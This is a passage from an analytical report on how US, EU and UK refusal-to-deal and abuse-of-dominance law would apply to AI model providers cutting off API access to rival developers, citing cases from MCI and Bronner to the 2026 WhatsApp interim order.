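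Lower courts turned such rulings into the essential facilities doctrine. Its best-known version comes from the Seventh Circuit's *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co.* (1983). The Seventh Circuit is one of the regional federal appeals courts, whose decisions bind only the courts below them. MCI was building long-distance lines and needed AT&T's local networks to reach its customers' telephones. Stanford's *The AT&T Breakup*, a teaching page, lists what MCI had to prove:

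1. a monopolist controls the essential facility;
2. a competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it;
3. the monopolist denies the competitor its use;
4. providing access is feasible.

MCI won its claim to AT&T's local networks, which MCI's president testified would be physically impossible to duplicate. The court also let the jury find that AT&T had deliberately supplied inferior connections, based partly on AT&T's own study, which had predicted degraded service and higher costs. But MCI lost its claim to AT&T's long-distance lines because it was building such lines itself and hadn't shown that building the rest was infeasible.

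### How later courts narrowed the duty

Two years after *MCI*, the Supreme Court decided *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985) without relying on the essential facilities doctrine. Ski Co. owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, and Highlands owned the fourth. The two companies had sold a joint pass for years before Ski Co. withdrew from it. Ski Co. also refused to sell Highlands lift tickets, even at the retail price, and refused to accept vouchers from Highlands customers, though it could have redeemed them for their full value. Highlands' share of Aspen skiing fell from about 20% to 11% in four years.

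The Court upheld a verdict for Highlands. The jury could conclude that Ski Co. had given up sales it would otherwise have welcomed in order to weaken a smaller rival.

In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), the Supreme Court placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required Verizon to share its local network with competitors. A law firm that bought its phone service from one of them complained that Verizon filled rivals' orders late or not at all. The Court held that the 1996 Act had not changed antitrust law, and that antitrust law gave Verizon no duty to help its rivals. Verizon had never shared its network voluntarily, so the Court could not infer its motives from its reluctance to share when required to. Project DISCO's *Antitrust in 60 Seconds*, an industry association's explainer, notes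 that the Court neither accepted nor rejected the essential facilities doctrine.

In *Pacific Bell Telephone Co. v. linkLine Communications, Inc.* (2009), independent internet providers bought wholesale connections from AT&T and competed with its retail internet service. They alleged that AT&T squeezed their margins between its wholesale and retail prices. AT&T's duty to sell to them came from telecoms regulation, not antitrust law. The Court reasoned that a company free to refuse a sale is also free to charge a high price for it. The retail price could be illegal only if it was below cost and AT&T was likely to recover its losses later.

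This rule would defeat most squeeze claims against a model provider. In the earlier example of 60 Opus sessions a month, the rival lost money at a price that covered Anthropic's costs, so it would have no claim unless Anthropic had a duty to supply it.

*Novell, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp.* (2013) is closer to AI because it was about software interfaces. In 1994 Microsoft gave outside developers early access to Windows 95 features that would let their programs work closely with its file browser, then withdrew its support for those features a few months later. Novell, which owned the word processor WordPerfect, had planned to use them and released its Windows 95 version late. Novell argued that Microsoft was protecting the Windows monopoly, because a popular program that ran on several operating systems made it easier for users to leave Windows.

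The Tenth Circuit ruled for Microsoft. It accepted that the two companies had dealt with each other voluntarily, but held that Novell also had to show that Microsoft had given up short-term profit in a way that made sense only because it harmed competition. Withdrawing the features may have cost Microsoft some Windows sales, but it helped Microsoft's own office programs, and the court considered the whole company's profit.

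#### Facebook's closed interface

The D.C. Circuit's *State of New York v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2023) is the nearest precedent for a provider that bars competing applications. Facebook let outside apps connect to its network through APIs, one of which helped users find friends who used the same app. In 2013 it barred developers from using the APIs for any product that "replicates a core Facebook product or service without our permission". Forty-six states, the District of Columbia and Guam sued in 2020, saying the policy suddenly cut off rivals and left their apps "broken or buggy".

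Anthropic's clause against competing products is very similar to Facebook's policy, including the need for approval. The court saw Facebook's policy as an ordinary refusal to deal. The policy was lawful for apps Facebook had never dealt with, and the states cited only seven banned rivals among about 10 million connected apps and websites. Facebook had also dropped the policy in 2018, and the banned companies had since closed or changed their business, so the judges saw no point in ordering access. They also treated the alleged degrading of rivals' service as a refusal to deal.

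Developers paid nothing for Facebook's interface, whereas they pay for every token they send to a model. A provider that turns away a paying customer gives up revenue, which makes it easier to argue that the refusal was predatory. But the outcome shows why a developer should sue quickly. By the time the appeals court ruled, the business was gone and an order could not save it.

### Suing after a cut-off

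If a company that sells a coding tool had bought access to Claude or GPT models for two years and then lost it, the *MCI* elements would apply roughly as follows.

| What the developer must prove | The evidence | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A monopolist controls the facility | The leader has perhaps 55% of enterprise API spending, and rivals sell models of similar quality | Fails |
| The developer cannot reasonably duplicate it | Other closed models, open-weight models, and Cursor's success in training its own | Fails for most tasks |
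| The provider denies its use | The provider has closed the account, though cloud companies may still resell the model | Usually succeeds |
| Access is feasible | The provider sells the same access to thousands of others | Succeeds unless capacity is short |

A developer that trains its own model while demanding access to a provider's is in a position like that of MCI, which competed with AT&T in long-distance service while seeking access to its local network. The developer's claim is strongest for work that only one model can do, such as advanced security research in the months when only Anthropic had a Mythos-class model. Even then, the restriction might end before a judge could rule.

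The *Aspen* exception looks more promising at first. Slawson's law review article about access to computing power, *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, lists the conditions the trial court used in the FTC's case against Facebook. The monopolist must have ended a voluntary and presumably profitable course of dealing, it must still sell the product to similar customers, and its refusal must suggest it is giving up short-term profit to harm competition. A developer that loses an existing API account can easily meet the first two conditions. A provider that won't sell to that developer even at list price also resembles Ski Co., which refused to sell Highlands tickets at the retail price.

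The lost-profit condition is much harder to meet. The earlier calculation of a refusal, using monthly figures for each of the developer's customers, shows why.

- If the developer had a good substitute, the refusal cost the provider 16.4 per customer. That is a clear sacrifice, but the substitute is also evidence that the provider has no monopoly.
- If the developer had no substitute and 60% of its customers moved to the provider's application, the refusal earned the provider 16 per customer at once. The provider's power is then easy to see, but it has sacrificed nothing. Under *Novell* the refusal is lawful.
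- If the developer had no substitute and only 30% of its customers moved to the provider, the refusal cost the provider 2 per customer. Here the developer can show both power and a sacrifice.

The exception therefore protects only developers whose customers would mostly not choose the provider's application. A provider whose computing capacity is full sacrifices almost nothing, whether or not those customers would choose its application.

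It is also unclear whether the exception covers new models. OpenAI kept its existing models in Cursor through the autumn of 2026 but withheld Astra. A court might decide that the two companies had a course of dealing in GPT models generally. It might instead decide that they had never dealt in Astra, so the exception would not apply. The second view is closer to how the D.C. Circuit reasoned about apps that had never had access. It also gives providers a reason never to supply a developer at all, and critics of *Aspen* have warned that a duty to continue dealing would discourage companies from starting.

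#### Attacking a condition instead

A developer may have a stronger claim if the provider attached conditions to its supply. In *Lorain Journal Co. v. United States* (1951), a newspaper refused to carry advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a local radio station. The Supreme Court held that this was illegal because it forced customers to abandon a rival. A dominant provider would face a similar claim if it supplied only developers who used no other company's models, and might face one if it sold its best model only together with its own application.

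The plaintiff must still show that the condition closed off a substantial part of the market. New York and the other states also challenged a 2011 Facebook policy that barred apps inside Facebook from linking to competing social networks. They lost because developers could still build separate apps for those networks, and because the states did not allege what fraction of developers the policy had discouraged from doing so. A developer should therefore record how many others accepted the same condition and which rival models lost business.

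### The provider's reasons

Courts disagree about how closely to examine a business justification. In the FTC's case against Facebook, the trial court said that a predatory motive must be the "only conceivable rationale" for giving up the profit. Under that standard, nearly every reason providers gave for the AI refusals of 2025 and 2026, from scarce computing power to fear of distillation, would be a sufficient justification.

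Older cases are less favorable to suppliers that refuse to deal. In *Eastman Kodak Co. v. Image Technical Services, Inc.* (1992), independent repair companies sued after Kodak limited their supply of spare parts for its copiers. The Supreme Court observed that a company may refuse to deal with competitors only "if there are legitimate competitive reasons for the refusal". On remand the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, upheld a verdict against Kodak. It presumed that protecting patented parts was a legitimate reason to refuse, but held that the evidence showed Kodak was using this reason as a pretext. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, declined to follow this approach in a similar case about Xerox.

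A provider would probably argue that its model is intellectual property too. In California, the developer could answer with evidence of pretext, such as the provider's internal messages about market share, or proof that customers posing the same copying risk kept their access. But the developer would first have to establish that the provider had a duty to deal, and the Ninth Circuit has become stricter about that. In 2020 it held that Qualcomm did not have to license its patents to rival chip makers, because licensing phone makers instead was more profitable.

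Slawson's examples show how hard it would be to judge a company's claim that it cut off rivals because computing was scarce. The claim is genuine if the company's own model improves greatly with the capacity it took from them, and false if its machines stand idle. But if the model improves only slightly, the court has to decide whether the small gain was the aim or an excuse. Slawson suggests comparing what the company gained from the extra computing with what it could have earned by selling it. For a model provider, the equivalent evidence would be its records of who received the capacity it took from the developer.

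### Should courts order access at all?

The Court gave three reasons in *Trinko* for caution about forced sharing. Forced sharing may reduce the incentive to invest, both for the monopolist and the rivals who would otherwise build their own facilities. It turns judges into "central planners" who must set prices and terms. And it makes competitors negotiate with each other, which may help them collude.

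Many scholars find this persuasive. Richard Posner, then a judge, argued that antitrust courts should not supply regulation that Congress has chosen not to enact. Herbert Hovenkamp, an antitrust scholar, also thinks forced cooperation should be left to regulators. Before he joined the Supreme Court, Stephen Breyer asked how a jury could find a "fair price" when the monopolist is the only seller, and what a court should do when costs change. A 2008 Justice Department report concluded that liability for simple refusals to deal with rivals should play no meaningful part in enforcing section 2, but the department withdrew it in May 2009. The think tank ITIF's *Amicus Brief in the Matter of State of New York et al.* (2022) defended Facebook on similar grounds, saying that a company that declines to give rivals free help in copying its core functions is simply competing.

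*The Essential Facilities Doctrine*, a law review article, calls the *MCI* test circular because a facility counts as essential if it meets the test's four elements, but applying those elements requires first deciding that the facility is essential. The article cites the legal scholar Phillip Areeda, who objected that the doctrine assumes all business assets are open to sharing.

Critics of *Trinko* answer that defendants have stretched it. Michael Kades, then a deputy assistant attorney general at the Justice Department, said the decision is much less powerful than it appears. He cited the dismissal of the states' case against Facebook as an example of reading it too broadly. Some participants in the hearings behind the 2008 report thought a court could often set terms without much trouble by using the price other customers pay.

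That answer is stronger for AI models than it was for Verizon. Verizon had to create new systems to share parts of its network that it had never sold separately, while model providers already publish token prices and sell to thousands of companies. But published prices leave out private discounts, and a court order that named one model would be nearly useless within a year. If the order covered future models, the judge would have to decide when safety justified a delay and what discount a rival should get.

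One participant in the hearings proposed a rule that protects the monopolist's profit by making a refusal illegal only if the rival had offered a price that fully made up for the customers the monopolist would lose to it. In the example where cutting the developer off earned the provider an extra 16 per customer, a developer that offered 16 more and was still refused would have a claim. The developer could afford that only if its application was better or cheaper to run than the provider's, so the rule wouldn't protect weak rivals. But users would gain little from lower prices, and the court would still need a reliable estimate of how many customers would switch.

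The investment argument is also strong for frontier models, because providers must keep paying to train new ones. It is weaker against an order to sell at the usual price than against an order to sell cheaply, because providers would lose much less of the revenue that funds training. The concern about collusion is weaker where the companies already negotiate with each other, as Anthropic and SpaceX do over computing power.

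### Live cases and the agencies' position

Recent cases have tested how broadly courts will define a refusal to deal. The Justice Department sued Apple in 2024, alleging that it keeps its smartphone monopoly partly by limiting what other companies' apps and devices can do with an iPhone. Apple replied that it has no duty to open its technology on terms that others prefer. A federal judge in New Jersey refused to dismiss the case in June 2025. Gail Slater, then head of the department's antitrust division, announced that the judge had rejected Apple's refusal-to-deal defence, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). In December the department also urged a court to reject several of Apple's arguments in a private suit about rival smartwatches (Perlman, 2025, *DOJ Weighs In On Apple Watch Antitrust Claims*).

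If courts accept the department's approach, a developer could avoid the *Aspen* conditions by arguing that a provider's restrictions are a way of keeping customers locked in. The D.C. Circuit rejected a similar argument from the department in the Facebook case, so a developer's prospects may depend on where it sues. The developer would still have to prove monopoly power, which is much easier against Apple than against any model provider.

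The best-known AI lawsuit of this kind concerns distribution. In August 2025 xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas, alleging that Apple's deal to build ChatGPT into the iPhone shut out competing chatbots such as xAI's Grok. The judge let the case go ahead that autumn. xAI is challenging an agreement between two companies, so it does not have to show that either had a duty to deal with xAI.

Google's search case shows that a court can order a company to give competitors access without finding that it had a duty to deal with them. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta held that Google had illegally kept its search monopoly by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default. In September 2025 he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he barred exclusive distribution contracts for Google Search and the Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors,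 which can include AI companies. Google appealed in January 2026 and the government cross-appealed in February. As in *Terminal Railroad*, the court ordered access to remedy a violation other than a refusal to deal. An AI developer might likewise gain access to a model through a successful case about exclusive contracts or an illegal merger.

Neither Slater nor her successor has proposed a duty to sell access to closed models. Slater praised open models in September 2025 for removing a barrier to entry, according to Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025). In April 2026 the division's acting head, Omeed Assefi, said he wanted America to be a "giant" in AI but was watching for improper collaboration and information-sharing between companies, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). The Justice Department's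 *Statements of Interest* lists its filings in other parties' lawsuits through July 2026, and none of those cases is about access to AI models.

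## Applying European Union and United Kingdom law

In 1970 Commercial Solvents, an American chemical company, stopped selling Zoja, an Italian drug maker, a raw material that Zoja used to make the tuberculosis drug ethambutol. Commercial Solvents had decided to make the drug itself through its Italian subsidiary. The European Commission, which enforces competition law across the EU, ordered the company to resume supply, and the European Court of Justice upheld the order in 1974. The court held that a dominant supplier of a raw material may not cut off an existing customer just because it wants to compete with that customer, if doing so risks eliminating the customer as a competitor.

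A provider that launched a coding tool and then refused to supply a rival tool would be acting much as Commercial Solvents did. Commercial Solvents argued that drug makers had other ways to produce ethambutol, but the Court gave these alternatives little weight because nobody had proved them on an industrial scale. Application developers can usually choose among several proven models, so the comparison is weakest on the availability of substitutes.

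The Court was applying what is now Article 102 of the EU's main treaty, which forbids companies from abusing a dominant position. A judge or competition authority asks whether the provider is dominant, then what type of abuse it may have committed, and then whether its conduct meets the conditions for that type. The choice of type often decides the case, because only some types require the developer to show that it cannot do without the model.

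### Dominance

A company is dominant if it can act largely independently of its competitors and customers. In *AKZO* (1991) the Court presumed dominance from a lasting market share of 50%, and the Commission rarely finds dominance below 40%. Anthropic's 55% of enterprise API spending would therefore be stronger evidence of dominance under EU law than under American law. But Menlo surveyed American buyers, so its figure is a poor guide to European market shares, and the market leader changed too recently for a 55% share to count as lasting.

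European law is more favourable to enforcers and claimants on timing than American courts were to the FTC in its case against Meta. The Commission can fine a company that was dominant when it committed the abuse, even if it has since lost its dominance, and a developer can claim damages for the same period.

Article 102 also covers abuse by several companies that are dominant together. It could in principle apply if every large provider refused the same developer, which is the situation Brookings worries about. The Commission would have to show that the providers were acting as one, which normally means that each could see what the others did and punish any that acted differently. Private discounts make it difficult for providers to see what the others are doing, and Anthropic offered Cursor more capacity when OpenAI gave notice.

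National laws can be stricter than Article 102. In *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, Zapata Sevilla describes section 19a of the German competition act, which lets the Federal Cartel Office restrain companies of "paramount significance" without finding them dominant. He doubts that its fixed list of forbidden practices fits a refusal to supply a model. Section 20 of the same act may help a developer more, because it protects a business that depends on one supplier and has no reasonable alternative, whatever the supplier's market share.

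### The strict conditions for a refusal

In the 1980s three broadcasters in Ireland and the UK each published a guide to their own television programmes. Magill, an Irish publisher, tried to sell a weekly guide covering all three, and the broadcasters stopped it by claiming copyright in their listings. In *Magill* (1995) the European Court of Justice upheld an order requiring the broadcasters to license the listings. No other source existed, viewers wanted a combined guide that the broadcasters did not offer, and the broadcasters had no good reason to refuse.

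*Bronner* (1998) made the conditions stricter. Oscar Bronner published an Austrian newspaper with 3.6% of daily circulation. He wanted to use the home-delivery network of Mediaprint, whose papers had about 47%. The Court said that a refusal would be an abuse only if

1. it was likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking for access,
2. the owner had no objective justification, and
3. the service was indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute.

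Bronner could sell his newspaper by post and in shops, and the Court held that these counted as substitutes even if they were less convenient. It was also not enough that he sold too few newspapers to pay for his own delivery network. He had to show that a second network would be uneconomic even for a publisher with a circulation like Mediaprint's. For AI, the equivalent question is whether a company with sales as large as the provider's could afford to develop a comparable model. Several companies have developed one, and a ten-person startup's inability to do the same would not help its case.

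In *IMS Health* (2004) the Court gave some weight to switching costs. IMS sold data on drug sales in Germany, which it had divided into 1,860 areas. Drug companies had helped design this map and built their own systems around it, so a rival with a different map struggled to find customers. The Court told the German judges to consider how much effort and money customers would need to switch. On that reasoning, a supplier of hospital software that had to repeat its accuracy tests with a new model would have a better claim than the maker of a coding tool that could switch in six weeks. The Court still required that the rival intend to offer a new product, as in *Magill*, and that the refusal eliminate all competition in the rival's market.

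The General Court, the EU's lower court, relaxed both requirements in *Microsoft* (2007). Microsoft had refused to give rival makers of server software the information they needed to work smoothly with Windows. The rivals were still in business, but the judges accepted that a risk to all *effective* competition was enough. They also accepted that the refusal held back technical development, without requiring proof that it had blocked a specific new product. A developer that survives on a weaker model but steadily loses customers could use this reasoning. However, Microsoft's rivals needed information about Windows itself, which ran on more than 90% of personal computers, and no other company could have sold them a substitute.

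Zapata Sevilla (2024) thinks courts should return to a stricter approach for AI models. He argues that the prospect of using a model in other markets helps fund its development, and that large technology companies' profits do not always cover their failures, such as Windows Phone and Google Plus. He would relax the indispensability condition but closely examine the provider's reasons, using objective signs of intent such as giving up short-term profit to weaken a rival, as in *Aspen*.

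That test would bring the main weakness of the American rule into European law, because it would allow a refusal that was immediately profitable, no matter how much harm it caused.

### When the developer need not show indispensability

European courts have limited *Bronner* to certain outright refusals. Deutsche Telekom let rivals use its local telephone lines, but until 2001 it charged them more for a line than it charged its own retail customers. In 2010 the Court held that this margin squeeze was an abuse in itself. The German regulator's approval of the wholesale prices did not excuse it, because the company could have raised its retail prices.

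*TeliaSonera* (2011) extended the rule to a Swedish company that had no legal duty to supply its rivals. Like the imputation test, the test uses the dominant company's own prices and costs. If Anthropic were dominant in Europe, the $2.36 that a rival would lose on the programmer who runs 60 Opus sessions a month would be evidence against it, although the same rival would have no claim in America under *linkLine*.

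The developer must still show that the squeeze can push out equally efficient competitors. In *TeliaSonera* the Court said that this effect is probable if the input is indispensable and the margin is negative. If the developer can buy a good model elsewhere for less, the squeeze may have no effect.

Slovak Telekom had to share its lines under telecoms regulation and did so on unfair terms. In 2021 the Court held that *Bronner* did not apply, because forcing a company to deal with a rival interferes with its freedom more than making it improve the terms of an existing deal. A dominant provider that serves a rival slowly, or on worse terms, can therefore be easier to challenge than one that refuses outright. In the Facebook case, the D.C. Circuit took the opposite approach and treated degraded service as a kind of refusal.

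Zapata Sevilla finds in the same judgment a reason for legislators not to create a duty to share models. *Bronner* also does not apply when a law already requires access, so such a duty would make abuse easier to prove as well.

In *Google Shopping* (2024) the Court upheld a €2.4 billion fine on Google for placing its own price-comparison service at the top of search results while its algorithms pushed rivals down. It added that a dominant company does not break the law every time it favours its own product. The legal scholar Inge Graef had already objected that the Commission was using such cases to require access for rivals without meeting the strict conditions for doing so.

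| What the dominant provider does | Must the developer show that the model is indispensable? |
|---|---|
| Refuses access to something it built for its own use | Yes (*Bronner*) |
| Leaves rivals too little margin | No, but good substitutes weaken the evidence of harm (*TeliaSonera*) |
| Supplies rivals on unfair terms | No (*Slovak Telekom*) |
| Ranks or treats its own product better | No, but the circumstances must make it unfair competition (*Google Shopping*) |
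| Closes a platform it built for outsiders | No (*Android Auto*) |

The last case is the most important for AI models. Android Auto puts phone apps on a car's screen. In 2018 Enel X, an Italian energy company, asked Google to let its app for finding and booking electric-car chargers work there. Google refused, saying that it admitted only media and messaging apps, and Italy's competition authority fined it more than €100 million. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that *Bronner* did not apply, because Google had built Android Auto "with a view to enabling third-party undertakings to use it", and not only for its own use. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance*, a legal blog post, quotes this wording.

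Drivers could still open Enel X's app on their phones, but Google's refusal of access could still be an abuse of dominance because access would have made the app more attractive. Google could refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or be technically impossible. Otherwise it had to build whatever was needed within a reasonable time, and it could ask for a fair contribution to the cost.

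### Is a model API a platform built for others?

A provider publishes its API so that outside developers can build on it, and it writes documentation and sets prices for them. The API is therefore hard to describe as built only for the provider's own use. It should make no difference that the provider also runs its own chatbot on the model, since Google used Android Auto for its own map app.

A provider could answer that tokens are an input, like the chemical that Zoja bought, and not an open platform. Android Auto connects an app to drivers who already use it, whereas a model API does not connect a developer to customers. The provider could add that if selling a product to outsiders made it an open platform, *Bronner* would apply only to products that had never been sold to them. Yet Mediaprint, the company in *Bronner*, delivered one newspaper that it did not publish. The Court has not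 decided this question, but its reasoning favours the developer. It applied *Bronner* to assets that a company had developed for its own business because ordering the company to share them would discourage investment. An order to sell to one more customer would discourage investment less when the provider already sells access at a price it chose.

On this view, Anthropic's clause against competing products would be a weak defence, because Google also opened its platform only to the kinds of app it chose, and the Court did not treat that limit as a justification. The ruling may also cover new models, because Enel X had never been on Android Auto. A developer denied a new model would then not need to prove that it had used that model before. A provider might still argue that a model it has given only to selected security partners was never open to everyone.

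The availability of other models matters less to which test applies than to whether the provider is dominant and how much harm its refusal can do. If the other models are good enough, the provider is not dominant and the claim fails at the first step. If the provider is dominant, they reduce the harm. *Android Auto* therefore helps a developer most when substitutes keep it in business but are not good enough to constrain the provider. In the earlier table of refusals, a developer that lost half its customers would probably lose its case under *Bronner*, because it was still competing, but would have a serious claim under *Android Auto*. Besanson would go further and judge any conduct by whether it materially raises rivals' costs or lowers their quality.

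### The WhatsApp cases

The closest dispute over access in AI concerns the messaging service WhatsApp. Other companies could offer AI assistants inside it through an API that its owner, Meta, provides for businesses. On October 15, 2025, Meta changed its terms to bar general-purpose assistants, which left only its own, Meta AI.

Italy's competition authority acted first. It was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp, and in November it added the new terms to the case. In December it ordered Meta to suspend the terms in Italy while the investigation continued. According to Wolters Kluwer's post, Meta's ban was a refusal to deal of the *Android Auto* kind, and so probably illegal in itself.

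The Commission opened its own case in December 2025. Meta let the assistants back in on March 4, 2026, but charged them a fee that was in practice equivalent to the ban. On June 9 the Commission ordered it to restore free access on the old terms within five working days. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Meta had at first sight abused a dominant position it had held since at least January 2023.

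For example, if the fee were 5 cents an answer and a user asked ten questions a day, the assistant's maker would owe about $15 a month for a person who might be using the service for free. The EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

Meta said it would appeal, objecting that OpenAI and other very large companies would get free use of a product that European businesses pay for. The objection has some merit, because nobody has shown that zero is the right price. But the Commission avoided having to set a price by restoring the old terms. In a case about a model, a regulator could avoid setting one by using the provider's published token price.

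The order lasts until the Commission decides the main case, or until June 2029 at the latest. Meta faces fines of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments in the full decision that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that strain on Meta's systems justified the ban.

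Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission must prove that access to WhatsApp is indispensable for rival assistants rather than merely attractive. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*, a law firm's analysis, argues that it must. It points out that the Commission also imposed interim measures on IMS Health in 2001, and that a court suspended them within months. But the Commission called the API an infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties", wording that closely follows *Android Auto*. If the courts accept that description, the Commission should not have to prove indispensability. Their ruling will matter to model developers because it would be the first on an API that AI companies depend on.

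The speed of the order is the most encouraging part for a developer. It came less than eight months after Meta changed its terms, while Enel X waited more than six years for its ruling from the Court. Such orders are rare, however. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*, another law firm's commentary, counts this as the second since the power took effect in 2004, after one against the chip maker Broadcom in 2019. Eight months is also about twice the average lag of open models behind closed ones, so an open substitute could be available before a developer wins its order.

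The harder obstacle is proving that a model provider is dominant. WhatsApp is valuable because people's friends already use it, and a rival cannot copy that by spending more on computing. No model provider has kept a clear lead for as long as the Commission says Meta had held its position.

### The Digital Markets Act

Unlike Article 102, the EU's Digital Markets Act, in force since 2022, does not require a finding of abuse. The Commission designates very large companies as "gatekeepers" for particular services, and they must then follow a fixed list of duties. The duties apply only to the types of service listed in the Act, which include search engines, operating systems, cloud computing and virtual assistants but not AI models.

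The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (April 2026) counted seven gatekeepers with 23 designated services, none of them an AI model or assistant. The Commission decided not to amend the Digital Markets Act, but said it would assess whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the Commission designated Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds on December 8, which matters for switching between clouds. Developers who buy Claude through Amazon will want to know whether the duties that come with designation also cover models that a cloud resells.

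According to Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence*, an AI company can come under the Digital Markets Act by offering a listed service and passing the size thresholds, or an existing gatekeeper can build AI into a service that the Commission has already designated. ICLE, an American think tank, notes that a new company whose AI service fits no listed category falls outside the Act, however large it becomes. ChatGPT might fit as a virtual assistant or a search engine, but the duties would then cover ChatGPT, so a developer buying GPT models through the API would gain little.

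On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, which addresses the risks that online services pose to the public. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists the resulting duties, which include risk assessments, audits and transparency reports. None of these duties requires OpenAI to supply developers. The EU's AI Act does not create a duty to supply either. It requires providers to give documentation to the companies that build on their models, which helps only those that already have access.

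The Digital Markets Act has so far helped AI companies mainly against the owners of older platforms. In July 2026 the Commission told Google to give rival AI assistants the same access to Android features as its own, with most of the changes due by August 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic could benefit as makers of assistants. As in the WhatsApp case, the companies that sell models are the ones asking for access.

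### The United Kingdom

The UK's Competition Act 1998 bans abuse of dominance in terms modelled on Article 102. British judges must generally follow principles that the EU courts laid down before 2021, including those in the cases from *Commercial Solvents* to *TeliaSonera*, though they can depart from them for good reason. *Slovak Telekom*, *Google Shopping* and *Android Auto* came later, so judges may consider them but need not follow them. A developer in London can therefore rely on the earlier margin-squeeze cases, but with less confidence on *Android Auto*, the ruling that would help it most if a provider refused it access.

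In 2005 the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal held that the owner of a Hertfordshire crematorium, which also ran a funeral business, had abused its dominant position by stopping a rival funeral director, Burgess, from using the crematorium. The market covered only a few towns, so a company can be dominant in a very small market. A developer might similarly argue that a provider dominates the market for models that do one specialised task, such as advanced security research, during the months when nobody else sells one.

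The CMA gained broader powers in January 2025 under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. It can give a company "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity if the company has

- substantial and entrenched market power,
- a position of strategic significance, for instance because many other businesses rely on it, and
- annual turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK.

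The CMA can then write rules for that company alone, such as a ban on discriminatory terms or on favouring its own products. If the company breaks a rule about fair payment and the two sides still cannot agree, the CMA can ask each for a final offer and choose one. The status lasts five years, and the CMA can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

These powers fit model providers better than the European list does, because they are not limited to named types of service. Size is no longer a barrier for Anthropic, whose revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, or nearly £26 billion at $1.30 to the pound. It is harder to show that a provider's market power is "entrenched", because the CMA must look at least five years ahead and the lead in the enterprise market has changed hands within the last three years.

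The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) made its first designations in October 2025, covering Google's search service and the mobile platforms of Apple and Google. The search designation includes the AI answers that Google shows in its results, but the CMA left out the Gemini assistant and said it would keep that decision under review. None of these designations covers the sale of access to a model.

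### One refusal under American and European law

Suppose a provider with 55% of the market launches a legal research tool, then cuts off a developer that has spent two years selling a similar tool built on the provider's model.

| Question | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Is 55% enough? | Probably not for monopoly, perhaps for an attempt to monopolise | Yes, if the share has lasted |
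| Can the developer use another model? | Then the model is not an essential facility | Then *Bronner* fails, but *Android Auto* may still apply |
| What if the refusal was profitable at once? | Lawful under *Novell* | No defence |
| What reason will do? | Almost any plausible business reason, in some courts | An objective reason, and a proportionate response |

The requirement of proportion comes partly from *United Brands* (1978), in which a banana supplier cut off a Danish distributor for advertising a competitor's fruit. The Court accepted that a dominant company may protect its interests, but only in proportion to the threat. If the provider said it feared the developer would copy its model, a European judge could ask why a ban on storing outputs was not enough, and why other customers posing the same risk kept their access.

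With the models on sale in December 2026, the developer would probably lose in both the United States and the European Union, because it could switch to a rival model of similar quality and the provider has not kept its market share. If one provider kept a clear lead for several years, an American court could still find that it had no duty to deal, but the Commission would have a strong case and could order the provider to restore access while it investigated.

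## Choosing a remedy: equal treatment and regulated access prices

An authority that orders a provider to supply a developer still has to decide the terms. If the provider can name any price, it can obey the order and charge more than the developer could ever pay. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, call equal pricing essential to open access for this reason. If the order fixes the price but not the quality, the provider can put the developer's requests at the back of the queue. An equal-treatment rule therefore has to specify

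- which companies it covers,
- which customers are "similarly situated", and so entitled to the same terms,
- the price, or a method for setting it,
- the measures of quality that must match,
- who checks, and
- how soon a dispute must end.

American lawmakers wrote such rules for railways, telephone networks and broadband, and each time left at least one of these points unsettled.

### Railway rates

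In the 1870s and 1880s, an American town with one railway often paid more to ship its goods than a town farther down the same line where several railways competed. Large shippers also got secret rebates. Midwestern states began to set maximum rates, but in 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that they could not regulate journeys that crossed state borders. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act the next year. According to vLex's *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*, Congress had considered over 150 bills in nearly twenty years.

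The Interstate Commerce Act required "reasonable and just" rates and made railways publish them. A railway could not charge more for a shorter journey than for a longer one on the same line "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions". The Interstate Commerce Commission, a new five-member agency, could investigate complaints and call witnesses. But it had to sue in federal court to enforce its rulings, as the University of Groningen's *The Interstate Commerce Act* explains.

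Two Supreme Court decisions in 1897 weakened the Act further. In one, the Court held that the commission had no power to set rates. The other concerned Troy, Alabama, which paid more than Montgomery even though Montgomery was farther along the line. The Court held that competition among railways at Montgomery could make its circumstances different from Troy's. This left Troy without protection, which it needed because it lacked competing railways. Gordon (1986), in *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*, says that the ruling left the clause with no practical effect.

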